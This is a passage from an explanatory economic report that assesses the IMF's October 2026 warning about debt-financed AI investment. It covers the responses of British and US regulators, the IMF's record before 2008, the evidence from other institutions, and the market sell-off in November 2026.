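Britain had accepted more of the advice on cybersecurity than on bank capital. In December 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the financial system, lowered its capital benchmark for banks from about 14% to 13%. The change was meant to boost lending and came with the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

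Two weeks after the October GFSR came out, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) urged the committee to carry out its capital reforms "as quickly as possible" and said the British finance ministry expected further proposals on loans within Britain. It also welcomed the committee's work on AI risks.

On 26 November the committee announced that the bank regulator would consult on lower capital requirements for domestic lending. But it kept the benchmark at 13% and warned that "reducing capital requirements much further would risk financial instability", Financial News reports. It had also kept a 2% buffer that it can release in a downturn, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026).

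These cuts are technically compatible with the IMF's advice, because a regulator could lower the general requirement and still add a charge for AI loans. By the same calculation as before, a one-point cut lowers the interest rate on a loan by only about 0.11 percentage points, so it would have little effect on how much AI companies borrow. But the Treasury wants bank rules to support investment, which makes a new charge on data-centre loans politically unlikely in Britain.

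In July the committee called for effective implementation of Britain's regime for critical technology suppliers, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee also described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which fits the IMF's call for transparency. In November the Bank for the first time asked financial firms to prioritise updating their core encryption, which quantum computers could one day break, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported.

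The Fed has begun to count AI companies' debts and commitments, which regulators would have to do before limiting them. But US regulators had eased other bank rules before the IMF's warning. They withdrew the guidance on loans to indebted companies and, in November 2025, relaxed a limit on the largest banks' leverage, partly so that banks could hold and trade more Treasuries. The looser limit could help in a bond sell-off, but it also leaves some bank subsidiaries with less capital.

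Any common rules on AI lending would probably have to go through the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies. Andrew Bailey chairs it, and Britain is taking over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies to which the board reports. In July 2025 the board recommended ways to limit nonbanks' leverage, but it can't force its members to adopt them.

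## How much weight does the warning deserve?

Most governments can ignore the IMF's advice, so its influence depends on whether they trust its judgement. IMF officials' worry about the AI boom grew unevenly in the year before the October 2026 warning.

### How the IMF's view changed

In October 2025, IMF staff were mainly concerned about share prices. The S&P 500 was more expensive relative to expected earnings than in about 96% of readings since 1990. The staff also estimated a fair price using thousands of versions of a model based on earnings growth, interest rates and the reward investors want for risk. The IMF concluded that shares were overvalued, though less than during the dot-com bubble, and that disappointing returns on AI investment could lead to a "sudden, sharp correction".

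A week before that report came out, Georgieva (2025) said in *Opportunity in a Time of Change* that the world economy was "better than feared, but worse than we need". She also compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier.

By April 2026 the war in the Middle East had become the main concern. Share prices worldwide had fallen 8% since February, according to the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East*, the executive summary of that month's GFSR. IMF staff thought a long war could slow AI investment, but judged the effect on financial stability "modest currently". In the GFSR's foreword, Adrian described AI investment as a growing vulnerability that "may be less urgent" than public debt and fragile bond markets.

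In August, Georgieva credited AI investment with helping the economy withstand inflation and trade tensions, according to The Star's *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks* (2026). On 7 October, she warned in a Singapore speech of risks from the AI boom, high energy prices and record public debt, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks* (2026). Six days later, the GFSR listed an AI correction among its three main risks.

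IMF officials have consistently seen AI as both a support and a danger, but the danger has moved up their list. Georgieva had warned about valuations a year before her Singapore speech, and in Singapore she still called AI "a positive demand shock", according to Prokerala's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026). The Chinese site Wallstreetcn therefore overstated the change when it described the speech as a turning point. It said the IMF had previously treated AI as a force that offset the energy shock, and for the first time ranked an unbalanced AI boom with oil and debt as a source of danger.

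### What evidence changed?

Share valuations can't explain why IMF staff became more worried about AI. By Adrian's measure, shares had become cheaper relative to earnings by June, before the staff's concern grew.

Debt is a better explanation. Hyperscalers had become major bond issuers, and their spare cash was shrinking. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $18.2 billion in the year to June 2025 to minus $7.6 billion in the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Drop Puts IMF Warning on AI Financing in Focus* (2026). The IMF staff's review of circular deals also showed how much funding depended on a few AI firms. More banks fell short in the IMF's stress test than a year before.

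Some evidence had improved. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 117% more than a year earlier. But much of that revenue comes from hyperscalers' spending, so it shows that the boom continued but is little help in judging whether the investment will pay off.

The staff also assessed a broader risk in October. They considered a fall in AI investment or profits for any reason, whereas in April they had considered what would happen if the war slowed AI investment. Their change of mind was therefore smaller than the move from "modest" to a leading risk suggests.

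### The IMF's record before 2008

The IMF failed to warn clearly of the 2008 financial crisis. Its April 2006 Global Financial Stability Report described a growing view that banks had "helped make the banking and overall financial system more resilient" by selling their loans to other investors. Two years later, those sales spread mortgage losses around the world.

In April 2007, after some subprime lenders had failed, the GFSR said the weakness in that market was "not likely to pose a serious systemic threat". That month's WEO predicted world growth of 4.9% in both 2007 and 2008. World output shrank slightly in 2009.

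The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from IMF management, investigated these mistakes in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). It blamed a "high degree of groupthink" and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis. Some staff had also felt unable to challenge the governments of powerful member countries. The GFSR had mentioned many of the dangers, but only in general terms, and the IMF's optimistic overall message overshadowed these warnings.

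Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned in August 2005 that new financial products might have made a severe crisis more likely. The IMF did not take up his argument in its main reports.

The October 2026 warning avoids some of these faults. The staff gave figures for the debts, explained how losses could spread, and criticised a boom centred in the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder. But after 2008 they may have a reason to warn too often, since missing another crisis would embarrass them more than a false alarm.

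The IMF's record gives more reason to doubt its reassurances than its warnings. In August 2008, IMF staff wrote that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three largest banks collapsed that October. The staff's finding that banks worldwide would mostly withstand an AI correction also relies on stress tests, although the tests have improved and banks now hold more capital.

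### What happened after the October 2025 warning?

Share prices mostly rose after the IMF published its October 2025 Global Financial Stability Report. The Nasdaq-100 was at about 24,600 when the report came out and peaked a year later at 31,361, about 27% higher. It then fell, but on 4 December 2026 it was still about 9% above its October 2025 level.

The first marked fall after the warning came in early 2026, following the outbreak of war and a jump in energy prices. An investor who had sold AI shares because of the IMF's warning would have missed a large gain. But the staff had not said when prices would fall, and strong profits, which they could not have known about, justified part of the rise.

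### Why is a risk warning not a forecast?

Unlike a forecast, which gives the most likely outcome, a risk warning describes something that could happen and would do serious harm. In October 2025, IMF staff estimated a 5% chance that world growth would fall below 0.5% over the following year. They now expect growth of 3.1% for 2026. This does not make the 5% estimate wrong, because that estimate also meant a 95% chance of growth above 0.5%.

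One year can't settle whether such an estimate was right, and even 20 years may not be enough. If the true chance is 5% every year and the years are independent, there is a 36% chance that growth never falls below the threshold in 20 years. It's easier to show that the staff understated the risk. If growth fell below the threshold in four of the 20 years, the 5% estimate would be hard to defend, because if it were correct, the chance of four or more such years would be less than 2%.

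The value of a warning also depends on how often the IMF gives one. Suppose five years in a century come just before a crisis, and the IMF warns in four of them. If it also warns in 60 of the other 95 years, four of its 64 warnings are right, or about 6%, barely above the 5% chance that any given year comes just before a crisis. If it warns in only ten of the other years, four of its 14 warnings are right, or about 29%.

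IMF staff described global financial stability risks as "elevated" in both October 2025 and April 2026, so governments learn little from that word. The finding that AI debt has grown is more informative because the staff could have found that it had shrunk.

Governments can also check the warning's individual claims. If companies cancelled many of the 14 circular deals without harming their lenders, the staff would have overstated the danger from those deals. The most important test would be a large fall in AI shares. If prices fell by 40% and stayed low for two years, but few investors had to sell and banks kept lending, the staff would have been wrong about the amplifiers. Rising share prices alone would not prove them wrong, because a boom can hide weaknesses caused by borrowing.

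### Do other institutions have separate evidence?

The BIS, the Bank of England and the ECB all warned about AI in 2026. According to an AI-generated summary, *bis warns of global risks from debt ai boom*, the BIS found in June that the five largest US hyperscalers would spend more than $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined, and that their spending plans were growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow. Zhang Tao of the BIS told Wu that a correction could be "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because financial firms are so interconnected. A faster correction would give central banks less time to respond, though it would not necessarily do more harm.

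The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned that outsiders can't see how AI companies finance themselves. ECB officials have emphasised high valuations and companies' unreported commitments. The institutions therefore agree that AI is a danger but stress different parts of it.

The institutions rely on much of the same evidence, including share prices, company accounts and analysts' forecasts, so if hyperscalers' accounts are misleading, they may all make the same mistake. Their officials also meet regularly and read one another's reports, which could encourage the groupthink that the evaluators found at the IMF.

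A simple formula shows how much this matters. If n institutions are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent institutions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If four institutions' judgements have a correlation of 0.7, they provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent judgements, or 2.5 if the correlation is 0.2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is probably high for judgements about share prices.

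It may be lower for debt. The ECB, the Bank of England and the Fed supervise banks and can see loans that companies do not disclose, which makes the Fed's estimate of the largest US banks' exposure especially valuable. The ECB and the Fed also counted technology companies' commitments by different methods, and both found at least $3 trillion. Their agreement makes the size of the obligations more certain, but it does not show that companies will fail to pay.

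The BIS also has a better record than the IMF. Its economic adviser William White warned for several years before 2008 that rapid credit growth could end badly. The crisis came years after his first warnings, which shows that even a good warning is little help in predicting when a crisis will start.

### Who thinks the danger is overstated?

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, argued in October 2025 that AI investment was not too large. It was less than 1% of US GDP, compared with 2–5% at the height of earlier technology booms, and he expected AI's economic benefits to far exceed the investment. His comparison has since become much weaker. The five largest hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, although some of it is abroad or unrelated to AI. In Singapore, Georgieva said that global AI investment was likely to match or exceed past investment in railways,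 electricity grids or telecoms as a share of GDP.

Briggs's other argument still holds. If AI eventually adds several trillion dollars to the economy, even spending at today's rate could be worthwhile for society. The IMF is mainly concerned about who lent the money and whether the gains will arrive before the loans fall due.

In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected talk of a bubble, saying his company saw "something very different". Nvidia's revenue has since grown greatly, so he was right that demand would stay strong. But he has an obvious interest in that view, and he can't know from chip orders whether his customers will earn enough to pay their debts.

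Both men spoke before the October 2026 warning, so neither was responding to the IMF's figures on circular deals. Adrian, who knew the IMF's evidence well, made a more recent case for moderation in a June speech, arguing that the market did not yet look like a classic bubble.

### Who thinks it is understated?

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist, was the IMF's second-highest official until August 2025. In The Economist in October 2025, she estimated that a crash as large as the dot-com one would cost US households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She estimated that lower consumer spending alone would reduce US growth by about two percentage points.

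Gopinath's estimate is much worse than the IMF's moderate scenario, in which world growth falls by about 0.4 points, mostly because she assumed a larger fall in share prices. A 20% fall in US shares might lower household spending by about 0.8% of GDP, as calculated earlier. On the same assumptions, a 49% fall, as in 2000–2002, would lower it by about 2% of GDP. Her estimate therefore fits ordinary assumptions about how households behave, but it doesn't measure how likely such a crash is.

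Michael Burry, an investor who became famous for betting against US mortgages before 2008, thinks hyperscalers' profits are exaggerated. In November 2025 he estimated that they would understate the cost of ageing equipment by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they assume chips last longer than they really do. That is about $59 billion a year, less than half of Alphabet's 2025 profit. Subtracting it from hyperscalers' profits would make their shares look more expensive, but it would not stop such profitable companies from paying their debts.

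### What have markets done since 13 October?

The Nasdaq-100 fell by 5.5% in the week to 16 October and had a worse week in November. The table combines figures from several EconoTimes reports with the latest close from trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026). The figure for 20 November is approximate.

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq-100 | Below October peak |
|---|---|---|
| October peak | 31,361 | – |
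| 9 October | 30,883 | 1.5% |
| 16 October | 29,188 | 6.9% |
| 19 November | 26,517 | 15.4% |
| 20 November | about 25,000 | about 20% |
| 30 November | 27,065 | 13.7% |
| 4 December | 26,895 | 14.2% |

*Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the index lost 10.4% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020, and that the main index of US chip makers lost 17.1%, its worst week since 2001. A bear market is a fall of at least 20% from a recent peak.

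Nvidia's shares dropped 14% on 20 November alone, after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). The AI cloud provider CoreWeave lost 12%. Anthropic, which had gone public that week, lost 8.5% on its second day of trading. Investors also thought the Fed was almost certain to raise interest rates in December.

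Prices then recovered quickly. The Nasdaq-100 gained more than 6% on 23 November, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025, according to *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). The index rose another 1.7% on 1 December, helped by Huang's reassuring testimony to Congress and a report of ambitious plans at OpenAI, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026).

Three days later the index fell by 2.6%, after another sharp drop in Nvidia's shares and a critical report about OpenAI's business. Investors again doubted that AI revenue could cover the cost of the infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). The index was still about 6.5% higher than at the start of the year.

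There is no good evidence that the IMF caused any of these moves. Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October, a week before the GFSR came out and a day before Georgieva's speech in Singapore. News reports attribute the later falls to Nvidia's accounts, interest rates and doubts about AI revenue. Investors could have worried about the same debts as the IMF without reading its report.

Georgieva's remark on 19 November is easier to test than the GFSR because she made a prediction. EconoTimes reports that she said enthusiasm for AI had become "way too high", and that she expected perhaps a little more correction but not a major one. The Nasdaq-100 fell by 5.6% the next day, a bigger drop than she had predicted, but by 4 December it was 1.4% higher than when she spoke. She was right about the direction for a day but wrong over two weeks, which shows little about her judgement.

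### Did the sell-off support the IMF's warning?

The November fall confirmed that AI shares could drop quickly and pull down the wider market. The S&P 500 lost 8.6% in the week to 20 November, and ten of its 11 sectors fell on the last day. Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, told Xinhua that "no market can weather a proper unwind of the tech trade".

So far there is less support for the IMF's fear that losses on shares would spread to lenders. US government bonds gave investors some protection on 20 November, when the ten-year yield fell by as much as 0.14 percentage points. A fall of that size would raise the price of a ten-year bond by about 1.1%. For an investor with 60% in shares and 40% in such bonds, the gain would have offset about a fifth of the loss from that day's 3.7% fall in the S&P 500. On 14 September, by contrast, shares and bonds fell together.

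Corporate bond investors had also stayed fairly calm. In November the Fed found that spreads on US investment-grade bonds had barely changed, although Lagarde reported that hyperscalers' borrowing costs had risen. These findings may not reflect the sell-off of 20 November. If the spread on a hyperscaler's ten-year bond had risen by half a percentage point, the bond would have lost about 4% of its value. That would hurt an investor who had borrowed to buy it, but Nvidia's shareholders had lost more than 40% since 6 October.

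A few weeks is too short a time to rule out trouble among lenders, because companies with long-term debts can keep paying for some time after their shares fall. The dot-com bubble began to burst in March 2000, but Winstar did not go bankrupt until April 2001, and WorldCom followed in July 2002. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, 11 months after the S&P 500 peaked.
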